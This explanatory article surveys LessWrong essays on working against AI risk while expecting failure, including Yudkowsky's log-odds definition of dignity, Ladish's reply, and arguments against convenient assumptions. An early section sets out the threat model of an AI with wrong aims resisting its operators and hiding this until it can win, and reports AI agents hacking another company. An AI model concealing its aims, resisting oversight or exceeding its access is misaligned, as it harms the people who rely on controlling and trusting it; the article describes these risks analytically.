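# Working on AI risk while expecting failure: dignity, "playing to your outs" and acceptance

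## The essays and the outlook they answer

Some people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence think they will probably fail and that everyone will die as a result. Since 2022 a handful of public essays, most of them on the web forum LessWrong, have debated how to keep working with that belief. The best known is "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" (the "2022 post"), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted there on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky proposed that people who see almost no chance of survival should aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and others responded with rival ways of facing the same odds.

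### Alignment and the case for catastrophe

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. This is difficult partly because developers train modern AI rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. They repeatedly adjust a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well, and can then inspect the outputs far more easily than whatever inside the network produces them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), as the Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

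Pessimists argue that training rewards a system for behaving well where its developers can see it, so the result may be a system whose real aims only happen to coincide with good behaviour under those conditions. Yudkowsky argues in the 2022 post that rewarding the appearance of friendliness will not produce friendliness that lasts once the system's abilities reach far beyond anything it met in training. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, a point known in the field as instrumental convergence. Pessimists conclude that a capable system with the wrong aims has a reason to resist its operators and to hide this until it can win. They add that developers cannot fully test for that moment in advance, and that a first failure might leave nobody to try again. Stopping development is the obvious remedy, but competition makes it difficult. Yudkowsky wrote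 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Parts of this look less hypothetical than they did in 2022. In the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while solving a problem. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), connected the episode with the old fear of systems that reach their goals by dangerous means. A break-in is still far less serious than extinction, and Hubinger himself called the risk from present models low. Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, collected objections to other parts of the extinction scenario. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could turn a design for a lethal virus into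 a working one, because so much depends on temperature, sequence and the order of assembly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls the forecast unscientific because nobody can prove or disprove it. Her objection is awkward for the pessimists, since by their own account the decisive evidence would arrive too late to be useful.

### How far the estimates differ

AI doom is the death or permanent disempowerment of humanity through AI, and a person's p(doom) is their estimated probability of it. The largest survey of AI researchers on the subject covered 2,778 of them in 2023. One version of the question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher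 because a minority gave very large numbers. The same paper reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question before the event began. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a representative sample, so the gap mostly shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. A December 2024 survey, whose results the commentator Hanania reproduced in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, found a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above.

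Estimates from named individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, at 10–20% and Yudkowsky above 95%. These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The 10–25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is his chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, from September 2026, is for the death of all humans within the next decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the odds of death or something close to it at 70% in July 2026, according to the blogger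 gcoleman86's second-hand account of a podcast in *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy*.

Forecasters can give equally high probabilities to much milder events, on the scale of a bad industrial accident. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Its median expert gave this a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster (a person with a proven record in forecasting contests) gave it 70%.

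In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) complains that p(doom) figures sound scientific but rest on no data. She is right that they are judgements, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. Her own article also blurs a detail by restating Hubinger's "within the next decade" as a chance of destruction by 2030. But the essays do not need the figures to be accurate, because they are written for someone who already believes the probability is high and are about what that person should do next.

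### LessWrong, MIRI and the authors

LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better with the help of probability theory and the psychology of bias. Many of them came to it through the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on those subjects. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000 and was working on alignment years before the large AI companies existed. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky recalls spending his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now regards as a mistake.

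Nate Soares is MIRI's president and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, he put the chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. His estimate rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, then fell again when he decided that the people who had impressed him there were handling the problem less well than he had thought. Jeffrey Ladish, who later directed Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, wrote the best-known reply to the 2022 post.

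The community has never agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe is. In April 2022, Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, cautioned readers that there was no broad consensus about p(doom), while leaning towards Yudkowsky's view. A commenter on that post called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier even among the alignment specialists closest to him.

### The practical problem

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that when humanity's chances of survival are low enough, it is hard to feel motivated by doubling them, because after rounding they only go "from 0% to 0%".

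Suppose a project would double humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. With 8.3 billion people alive, the extra tenth of a percentage point is worth 8.3 million lives in expectation, before counting future generations. That is an overwhelming reason to do the project, but it provides weak motivation, because everyone still dies in 998 cases out of 1,000, and the people who did the work will almost certainly never see it make a difference.

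*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes how people who care about survival, but think nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it, often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. They lie in bed depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. Ideally, they would change their psychology so that tiny probabilities motivated them in proportion to the stakes, but few people manage it.

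The essays are attempts to find a frame of mind that ordinary people can hold. It has to keep them working without requiring a false belief about the odds, since someone who can work only while expecting success will be constantly tempted to expect it. Yudkowsky and Ladish agree on both requirements but disagree about which words and feelings meet them, and the answer depends a good deal on the person.

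### The essays in order

- From 2015: Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, wrote *Replacing Guilt*, a series for his blog Minding Our Way on working for a better future without guilt as the motive, which includes the advice to unhook one's "grim-o-meter", the inner gauge of how grim to feel, from the state of the world.
- 5 September 2021: in the first of the debates that MIRI later published as the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", Ngo and Yudkowsky began with Yudkowsky's statement that alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult".
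- Early September 2021: in a chat that MIRI released that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that the way to get ready for a miracle nobody could foresee was probably to try "to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he thought likeliest.
- 2 March 2022: in the last of the MIRI logs, Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, discussed how a disaster might unfold, and Yudkowsky offered to describe a version with "an unrealistic amount of dignity".
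- 1 April 2022: Yudkowsky published the 2022 post, in which he made dignity a quantity, measured by how much a person improves humanity's odds of survival.
- April 2022: Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy and rejected his name for it, preferring a card player's term for looking out for the remaining ways to win.
- April 2022: the alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout argued against retreating into private life and against dignity as a motive, on the ground that a search for plans that win will turn up better plans than a search for dignified ones.
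- April 2022: Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* advised worried readers to form their own estimates, be gentle with themselves and avoid rash action.
- 6 April 2025: Ruby returned with a much longer guide, on how to live with painful feelings about doom and still pursue what is worth having.
- By 8 December 2025: in his essay on sanity, Yudkowsky gave his own three methods for keeping his head, chief among them a plain decision to do so, and predicted that hardly anyone could copy them.

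The cluster of replies in April 2022 had a cause besides the post. Ruby noted that in the same two weeks several AI laboratories published highly impressive results, and LessWrong filled with calls to pull "fire alarms" and with people deciding to enter the field. Some readers also found the post itself deeply distressing.

### Was the 2022 post a joke?

The date caused lasting confusion, which Yudkowsky partly invited. Most of the 2022 post consists of imagined questions and his answers, and the last group begins by asking whether it is all just an April Fools' joke. He replies "Why, of course!" but then partly takes this back, calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters become that desperate. The imagined questioner is relieved, then puzzled, and asks how to decide which mental world to live in. Yudkowsky answers that one should figure out what is true and let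 nothing else count. Shortly before this exchange, he wrote that people liable to panic should have "an easy line of retreat". Calling the post a joke seems to offer that retreat to readers who would rather not believe him.

Many readers took it at face value or could not tell. A commenter under Ruby's guide dismissed the post as mostly a joke, and a reader on another thread wondered whether MIRI still had a coherent strategy. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI answered that reader, noting that Yudkowsky and Soares had both endorsed the answer. According to the answer, only the title and the reply about April Fools' were jokes. The title was a joke because MIRI had announced no such strategy, and a way of motivating oneself is hardly a strategy. The rest stated Yudkowsky's views with no more exaggeration than usual, though he used "0%" loosely.

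Ladish had reached nearly the same conclusion in a different way. He pointed out that he had heard Yudkowsky say basically everything in the post on other days of the year, and he linked to a collection of passages from the MIRI conversations about dying with more or less dignity. This is good evidence, because the earliest passage predates the post by about seven months and comes from a conversation about research priorities, where Yudkowsky had no reason to joke.

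The endorsed comment also corrected some readings of the title. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or to share any particular p(doom). A plurality of its research leadership, weighted by each person's influence on the organisation's decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low. Views among its researchers as a whole varied more. Of the five who had answered a survey on the question a year earlier, two put the danger at 96% and 98%, and the other three at 66%, 70% and 70%.

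## Dignity measured as log odds of survival

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky defines the units of dignity as "over humanity's log odds of survival", and he meant this part of the post seriously. A project that doubles a very small chance of survival earns humanity one bit of dignity, whether or not humanity survives. He measures the gain against what would have happened without the project, so work that changes nothing earns no dignity.

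Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people could reach even if everyone dies. Survival is all or nothing and, in his view, unlikely, so he advises readers not to invest all their emotion in it. Anyone who does useful work can still improve the odds a little. He also says that whoever adds one dignity point to humanity's total personally dies with a hundred.

Other passages in the post sound more like a concern for reputation. Yudkowsky writes that it would look better on humanity's tombstone if somebody had warned the managers of the fatal AI project, even if the managers then found reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead. This fits his definition only because there is a small chance that managers might heed a warning. The ordinary meaning of dignity is wider. One commenter pointed out that a person who chooses to die while well and happy may act with dignity without improving anyone's odds of survival,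 and another saw more dignity in enjoying the time left than in persisting with something futile. Yudkowsky gives the word a technical meaning, and several of the arguments about the post come from readers who kept the ordinary one.

### The logistic success curve

If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p). A 20% chance, for example, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and in base 2 their unit is the bit:

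log₂(p / (1 − p))

Each extra bit doubles the odds. An even chance scores zero, and anything worse has a negative score.

Yudkowsky describes log odds as the scale on which the "logistic success curve" becomes a straight line. Grogan-Kaylor (2024), in *The Logistic Curve Is A Theoretical Construct*, derives the curve from that assumption. He starts with log odds that rise linearly with an input x, exponentiates both sides of the equation and solves for the probability p. The curve is a stretched S, almost flat near 0%, steepest at 50% and almost flat again near 100%. If x is how well humanity has prepared for advanced AI, a badly prepared humanity can improve a good deal and still have almost no chance. Yudkowsky places humanity there, in what he calls the basement of the curve.

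The same progress stays visible on the log-odds scale. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) says this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, and recommends it when a small difference between two probabilities matters more than subtracting one from the other would suggest.

| Chance of survival | Log odds in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 |
| 0.2% | −8.96 |
| 0.5% | −7.64 |
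| 1% | −6.63 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 66.7% | +1 |
| 99% | +6.63 |

A chance of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, and no finite gain in bits can raise it. Yudkowsky's "0%" was rounded, so it matters how small a chance he meant, and readers could not tell. A colleague at MIRI took him to mean a chance so low that nobody could say how low, and one that could improve a lot without reaching 10%. The colleague would have been shocked if he had meant one in a billion. One in a billion is about −30 bits and one in a thousand is about −10, so two people who both say "basically zero" can be 20 doublings apart.

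### Bits and percentage points

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one bit of log odds, and so does raising it from 50% to 66.7%. But the second improvement adds 16.7 percentage points and the first only 0.1, so the second is worth about 167 times as much to anyone who only wants humanity to survive.

For many decisions, using log odds instead of probability makes no difference. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so two sure improvements from the same starting point rank the same on either scale. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.3% beats one that raises it to 0.2%. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's rule gives any different advice from "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. The reply described it as maxipok for people who start near zero. Such people will find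 no project that saves the world by itself, but they may find many that make some other project more likely to work. The reply said that electing a president who understood the danger would not solve alignment, but would make "letters from Einstein" more likely to have an effect, as his letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb did. Partial progress of this sort shows up when measured in bits but rounds to zero in percentages.

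How hard a person has reason to work depends on whether they value log odds or the probability of survival. Suppose gaining one bit takes a year of labour whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 50%. Someone who valued bits for their own sake would have equal reason to do the work in either case, while someone who valued survival would have 167 times as much reason at 50%.

### What an optimist and a pessimist can agree on

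One commenter disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but thought the unit was good. He imagined that researchers had solved ontology identification, the problem of working out what an AI system knows when it represents the world in an alien way. Someone who had put the risk of doom at 20% might now put it at 10%, and would say that the discovery had cut the risk in half. Yudkowsky, starting from 99%, might go to 98% and say that it had cut the risk by about 1%. Their gains in log odds of survival are similar, 1.17 bits for the first person and 1.01 for Yudkowsky, even though they seem to disagree wildly about the value of the discovery.

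The commenter concluded that people confuse two questions, how much a piece of work helps and how doomed humanity already is, and that most of the real disagreement is about the second. Another commenter compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit is worth about 3.3 bits whether you think there are three dials or ten. If this is right, people with very different p(doom) should be able to agree on which alignment projects are best. They will still disagree about how much alignment research deserves compared with everything else, because that depends on how many percentage points it adds to the chance of survival. The same work might add ten points by an optimist's estimate and one by a pessimist's.

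How closely the optimist and the pessimist agree on the gain from a piece of work depends on how success comes about. A third commenter supplied a model in which they agree exactly. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some threshold T, and that quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The natural log odds of success are then (m − T)/s. Work that raises m by d adds d/s to the log odds whatever the value of T, so the optimist and the pessimist can disagree widely about T and still credit the work with the same gain.

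With a bell curve in place of the logistic distribution, the result no longer holds. Half a standard deviation of progress then adds 1.2 bits for a person who starts at even odds, but 2.2 bits for one who starts three standard deviations short. The problem is bigger if humanity has several independent ways to survive and needs only one of them to work. A new long shot with a 0.1% chance of working then adds about 0.1 percentage points to any pessimist's estimate, which is one bit for someone who starts at 0.1% but only 0.14 bits for someone who starts at 1%. Bits are the natural unit if many things must all go right, since doubling the chance of any one of them doubles the chance of survival. Pessimists about alignment tend to see the problem that way, but an optimist may not.

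One reader questioned the purpose of the log odds, saying they had never seen an argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for the mathematics to be useful. The combination lock example makes the idea clear, but a lock's dials can be counted, while the obstacles to humanity's survival can't be counted in the same way.

### The gamble objection

Maximising average log odds can mean choosing a lower overall chance of survival. A commenter on the post asked readers to compare a sure 0.5% chance with a coin flip between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin flip gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall. But its two possible log odds, −9.96 and −6.63, average −8.30, which corresponds to a sure chance of only 0.32%. (Averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.) Someone who maximised average log odds would therefore choose the sure 0.5%.

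Above 50%, someone who maximizes average log odds can make the opposite mistake, taking a gamble that lowers the overall chance of survival. A coin flip between 99% and 99.9% gives an average chance of 99.45%, but its average log odds equal those of a guaranteed 99.68%, so this person would choose the flip over a guaranteed 99.6%.

This conflicts with expected-utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under uncertainty. *Why you must maximize expected utility* explains the theory's central result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved. Anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as though they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose whatever had the highest average utility. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, there are only two outcomes, which can be scored 1 for survival and 0 otherwise. The average utility of any plan is then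 its probability of survival. A coin flip between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival is therefore equivalent to a 0.55% chance, and the intermediate stage can't matter.

With average log odds, the intermediate stage does matter. If the coin flip and humanity's fate resolve together, the gamble scores −7.50 bits, the same as a sure 0.55% chance of survival. If people first learn which side came up, it scores −8.30. A free test that would reveal whether the true chance is 0.1% or 1% therefore lowers the score by 0.8 bits on average, although it harms no one. The commenter pointed out that a person with these preferences would sometimes avoid learning about humanity's chances, an awkward result for an essay that tells readers to figure out what is true. They could also be exploited. With the test scheduled, they would pay to swap the gamble for the sure 0.5%, and if someone then cancelled the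 test, they would pay to swap back. *Why you must maximize expected utility* recalls that Yudkowsky himself had explained, years earlier, how breaking one of the axioms can turn a person into a "money pump".

Another commenter replied that a unit of measurement doesn't have to be a unit of utility. People count their wealth in dollars without believing that the second million is worth as much as the first. This answers the objection if dignity is only a measure, but it doesn't explain why anyone should choose that measure.

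The main defence in the thread compared the problem to repeated betting. If a gambler stakes everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy, he gains on average, but after ten such bets he has only about a 0.12% chance of not being bankrupt. Gamblers who expect many more bets do better to stake a fraction of their money each time, as maximising the logarithm of wealth recommends. The defender argued that playing for log odds makes sense in the same way, provided that there will be further chances to add bits and no later chance to add a large amount of probability at once. On this view, one should play for log odds in the short term, at least until humanity's chance of survival is no longer very low, and for absolute probability in the long term.

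We can check this on the original gamble by assuming that the percentages describe humanity's chances without further help, and that later work adds the same number of bits in every case.

| Bits added later | Sure 0.5% becomes | Coin flip between 0.1% and 1% becomes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 13.8% |
| 7 | 39.1% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 70.9% |

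The gamble is better if little help is coming and worse if a lot is. The switch happens at about five bits of help, because further help moves the lucky side of the coin towards the top of the curve, where extra bits add little to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky expects only a few more bits from a handful of projects, along with a good deal of bad news, so the gamble is better on his forecast. But he also says that if humanity survives, it will probably be through a surprise nobody foresaw, and that how well people can use the surprise depends on how much dignity they had built up beforehand. The calculation agrees with him, since even a 0.4% chance of a ten-bit surprise makes the sure 0.5% the better choice if no other help is coming.

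Anyone able to do this sum, however, can compare the final probabilities directly and doesn't need average log odds. The commenter who raised the gamble added that a person who expects to gain bits from later bets should already have raised their estimate, since today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold tomorrow. Once the estimate includes later help, averaging log odds counts that help twice. The betting defence therefore justifies log odds as a rule of thumb for people who cannot see how their work will combine with what comes later. Nearly everyone in the field is in that position, but the defence doesn't show that log odds are what one ought to want.

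### A new goal in place of a false belief

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* sorts the possible responses to paralysis into changing one's psychology, changing one's beliefs and changing one's goals. Changing one's beliefs means persuading oneself that one's actions can make survival likely. The summary calls this "hope", though "optimism" is the better word, since people can hope for things they think improbable. On this reading, Yudkowsky changes the goal from humanity's survival, which takes only the values 0 and 1, to raising the log odds of survival through one's own actions. Log odds can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a person can make progress on the new goal while fully expecting to die.

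Both changes can lead a person to choose worse plans. According to the summary, a false belief does more damage because people draw inferences from their beliefs. Somebody who talks himself into thinking survival is likely will then make poor predictions about AI and poor decisions based on them, a danger Yudkowsky stresses in his answer on convenient assumptions. Changing a goal doesn't alter a person's beliefs about the world.

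For sure improvements from a given starting point, maximizing the log odds of survival leads to the same choices as maximizing the probability of survival. The two goals can lead to different choices between gambles, and the words "my actions" create a second problem. Someone who wants to raise the log odds personally may prefer leading a project that adds one bit to assisting on someone else's project that adds two. That would be a mistake if the aim is survival, and Yudkowsky's remark that a person earns a hundred dignity points for each one they help humanity gain does nothing to discourage it.

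MIRI staff described the change more modestly. They said the goal was still to maximise the chance that humanity survives and flourishes, and that the reframing was meant to protect people from wishful thinking. Another commenter compared this to training computer programs to play games. Programmers want the program to finish the game, but they often reward it for clearing a level or picking up a key, because it can't learn from a reward it almost never receives. The comparison also suggests a risk, since programs trained this way sometimes learn to keep collecting keys instead of finishing the game.

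### The plain expected-value case

Perhaps no substitute goal is necessary. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* relays an argument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that even if humanity is probably doomed, the expected value of trying hard is on the order of saving a planetary civilisation. If survival would lead to a future as populous as a thousand Earths, then raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points is worth one Earth in expectation. The post advises taking in the bad news and then carrying on maximising expected value "in the normal way". It treats worrying about risk that nobody can change as a mistake, like worrying about money already spent.

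In theory, maximizing the probability of survival is cleaner than maximizing dignity. It needs no new definition of success, handles gambles correctly, and explains why one bit of log odds matters more at 50% than at 0.1%. Its weakness is that people do not feel expected values, which is the problem Yudkowsky started with.

Some readers also objected to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. One commenter would never accept a year of torture for an astronomically small improvement in the future, and said that with Yudkowsky's apparent estimate he might have given up alignment research. Another had understood people at MIRI to be against justifying work this way. The person who replied agreed that below some probability the work would be pointless, and that raising humanity's chances from 1 in 10^(10^100) to five times that would not be worth anybody's effort. But they thought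 a chance like 1 in 100 was far too high to justify spending the remaining years on sudoku and Netflix.

Dignity gives no such stopping point. Multiplying a chance by five earns 2.3 bits whether it starts at 1% or at 1 in 10^(10^100), so a person who pursued bits would keep working at odds that even the defenders of the work call hopeless. Whether to work at all depends on the real probability and the stakes, but using Yudkowsky's unit assumes the work is worth doing. At a 0.1% chance, that assumption does little harm because the expected-value case for working is strong.

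### Rest and giving up

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky first imagines being asked whether dying with dignity means accepting the certainty of death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle. He replies "Don't be ridiculous" and asks how that would increase the log odds of Earth's survival. By his definition, giving up earns no dignity because it doesn't improve the odds of survival. He also refuses to feign calm, writing that if he regrets his planet's death then he regrets it, and that pretending otherwise would be beneath his dignity.

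The title gave many readers the opposite impression. One commenter said that aiming to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and Ladish found the phrase demotivating.

Yudkowsky allows for rest. He fought hardest when survival looked like roughly an even chance. He says that he deliberately borrowed against his future to do it, that he burned himself out to some degree, and that he does not regret the choice. By 2022 he was taking time "partways off" and trying a little less hard. He gives two reasons. The first is that nobody can fight at maximum all the time, and effort matters most when survival is near an even chance. That is true in percentage points but not in bits, because a year's work that doubles the odds is worth the same at 50% as near zero. In deciding how hard to work, Yudkowsky therefore falls back on the ordinary probability of survival.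 The second reason is that he has already earned a lot of dignity and can be kind to himself. This is humane, but his definition does not support it, because past bits do not make the next one less valuable.

The steepness of the curve does not settle how much a person should rest, because, as the expected-value argument implies, an hour's work may be worth 167 times less than it was and still be worth more than anything else they could do with the hour. The betting analogy gives a better reason to rest. Someone who stakes all their health on one year's effort may have none left if a real opening appears later, which is when Yudkowsky most wants people to be ready. He does not quantify any of this. He says that a person who fights marginally longer dies with marginally more dignity, provided they do not deceive themselves about how it will probably end.

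## Why hopeless odds do not justify convenient assumptions

Anyone who takes the expected-value case seriously at very low odds will sooner or later meet a tempting argument, which Yudkowsky takes up as the second imagined question of the 2022 post. Somebody has a clever scheme for saving the world, and there are good reasons to think it is almost certainly doomed. But if those reasons are right, everyone dies anyway, so why not act as if the scheme will work? The argument has four steps:

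1. If my scheme cannot work, everyone will die.
2. If everyone will die, nothing I do matters.
3. So my choice matters only in the worlds where my scheme can work.
4. So I should act as if it can.

Yudkowsky uses "comfortable improbability" to mean an unlikely assumption that people adopt because it makes their plan look workable. In probability terms, they "condition on" it, meaning they reason as though it were true and set aside every world where it is false.

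### Which worlds can be ignored

The argument for convenient assumptions is partly sound. Someone choosing between two plans only needs to know how their results differ, so worlds where both plans end the same way don't affect the choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is too hard for anybody to solve in time. In those worlds, humanity goes extinct whether someone spends the decade on research or on holiday, so any advantage of research must come from the other 10%. Worlds where alignment is so easy that humanity survives whatever anyone does don't affect the choice either.

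The argument leaves out too many worlds. A person can ignore the worlds where no plan makes a difference, but there may be many others where this scheme fails and a different plan would have worked. For example, if a scheme relies on AI companies sharing their safety research and they refuse, a law or a better way of inspecting AI systems might still have helped.

Even if the scheme fails, it will also have taken money and researchers from other plans, and it may have done damage of its own. If everyone is going to die, other things still matter to anyone who cares about more than survival. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech written for the Secular Solstice gatherings, Speyer says that people who force themselves to be optimistic may lose their commitment to truth and their last chance to eat, drink and be merry.

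It is a further mistake to go from "only these worlds matter to my choice" to "I should act as if I live in them", because the probability of those worlds still determines how much the scheme is worth. A parent choosing between ten years on a long shot and ten years of evenings with their children needs to know how likely the long shot is to succeed.

### Three assumptions at 20%

Suppose a scheme needs three independent assumptions to be true, and each has a 20% chance. The chance that all three hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Say that if they do hold, the scheme gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, compared with almost none without it. The alternative is a modest investment, such as training more people who can check whether an AI system is safe, which adds only two percentage points to the chance of survival but does so in 60% of possible worlds, including those where the three assumptions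 hold.

| | Gain if all three assumptions hold | Average gain over all worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | 50 points | 0.4 points |
| Modest investment | 2 points | 1.2 points |

The scheme is a third as good as the investment, but it looks 25 times better to someone who has conditioned on the three assumptions. If it also lowered the chance of survival by half a percentage point in the other 99.2% of worlds, it would do more harm than good.

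These numbers are for odds that are poor but not hopeless. A real pessimist would say that an investment of this kind adds perhaps 0.02 points in 60% of worlds, or 0.012 on average, and that a reckless scheme can't do much harm because there is hardly any chance of survival to lose. On those figures the scheme, at 0.4 points, is worth far more than the investment. So very low odds do favour long shots, as long as the estimates for the long shot are honest. But if each assumption really has a 5% chance, the scheme is worth only about 0.006 points, less than the investment. At hopeless odds the decision therefore depends mostly on whether the inventor has overestimated the scheme.

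It matters just as much whether the assumptions are independent. Yudkowsky had warned years earlier against multiplying a string of small probabilities. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%. The rule, as *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes it, is to multiply conditional probabilities, estimating each stage assuming all the earlier ones succeeded. If one hopeful assumption about AI is true, others may well be true too. If the first assumption has a 20% chance, and the other two each have a 60% chance once the earlier ones hold, all three hold 7.2% of the time. The scheme is then worth 3.6 points, three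 times as much as the investment.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's main reply to people who adopt convenient assumptions is that humanity survives in different worlds from the ones they imagine. In his view, the survivors are people who kept living in an awful reality and improved their chances where they could, so they had the resources and sanity to use a lucky surprise when it came. He thinks some surprise is much more likely than the particular one a convenient assumption requires.

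Yudkowsky's claim about who survives is a forecast, and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a very different one in *Success without dignity*. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stops growing and has no surprising insights. He writes that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and that a bed net full of holes may still keep out malaria. If he is right, some of the survivors will have been careless and lucky. That weakens Yudkowsky's claim, but it doesn't help someone who invents a convenient assumption. Karnofsky thinks that many ordinary measures, such as research, standards, security and good relations with regulators, each help a little across a wide range of worlds. Someone who plans for only one world gives up more if ordinary work helps in many.

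Yudkowsky also says people don't stop at one comfortable improbability. They meet another unpleasant fact, say they are doomed if it is true, assume it is false, and lose count of their assumptions. At 20% each, two assumptions leave 4% of the probability and three leave 0.8%. He says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make exactly one, ever. That is a rule of thumb, since three assumptions at 50% leave more of the probability (12.5%) than one at 10%. The combined probability is what matters, and he thinks people who reason this way usually aren't tracking it.

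His third reply is that first estimates of the chance of success are far too high in a field like AI alignment, which he says is like rocket prototyping and computer security, but worse. Nobody has done it before, nobody can test it fully in advance, and some of the forces involved work against the designer. He guesses that a scheme even he thought certain to work in theory would have perhaps a 50% chance of working in practice, and that one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He gives no data for either guess, and the second can't be literally true of every scheme.

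In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, Raemon (2024) describes asking three junior alignment researchers to play the puzzle game *Baba Is You* without the usual freedom to experiment. Each had to write a complete plan for a level and put a probability on every step. All three said their level was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. Each did this three times with a new assumption, though one researcher lowered the estimate to 60% at one point, and all nine assumptions were false. If the estimates had been accurate and the predictions independent, that would happen about once in 40,000 tries.

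The predictions weren't independent, since each person made three about the same level, and three people are very few. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people did better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. Raemon also points out that designers make puzzles counterintuitive on purpose, although puzzles give clearer feedback than research does and always have a solution. The players were therefore right that something had to work, but wrong to conclude that the one idea they had thought of was probably it. The inventor is in a worse position, because alignment may have no solution.

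Yudkowsky's last reply is that schemes of this kind usually do harm. Someone who answers every objection with "if not, we're all doomed anyway" will answer objections about side effects in the same way, and so will fail to reject dangerous schemes as well as useless ones. Such schemes also take resources from better work. A commenter on Ladish's essay added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people with bad plans can outweigh many with good ones. Violent or dishonest schemes are the extreme cases, but a legal, honest scheme can also close off other chances.

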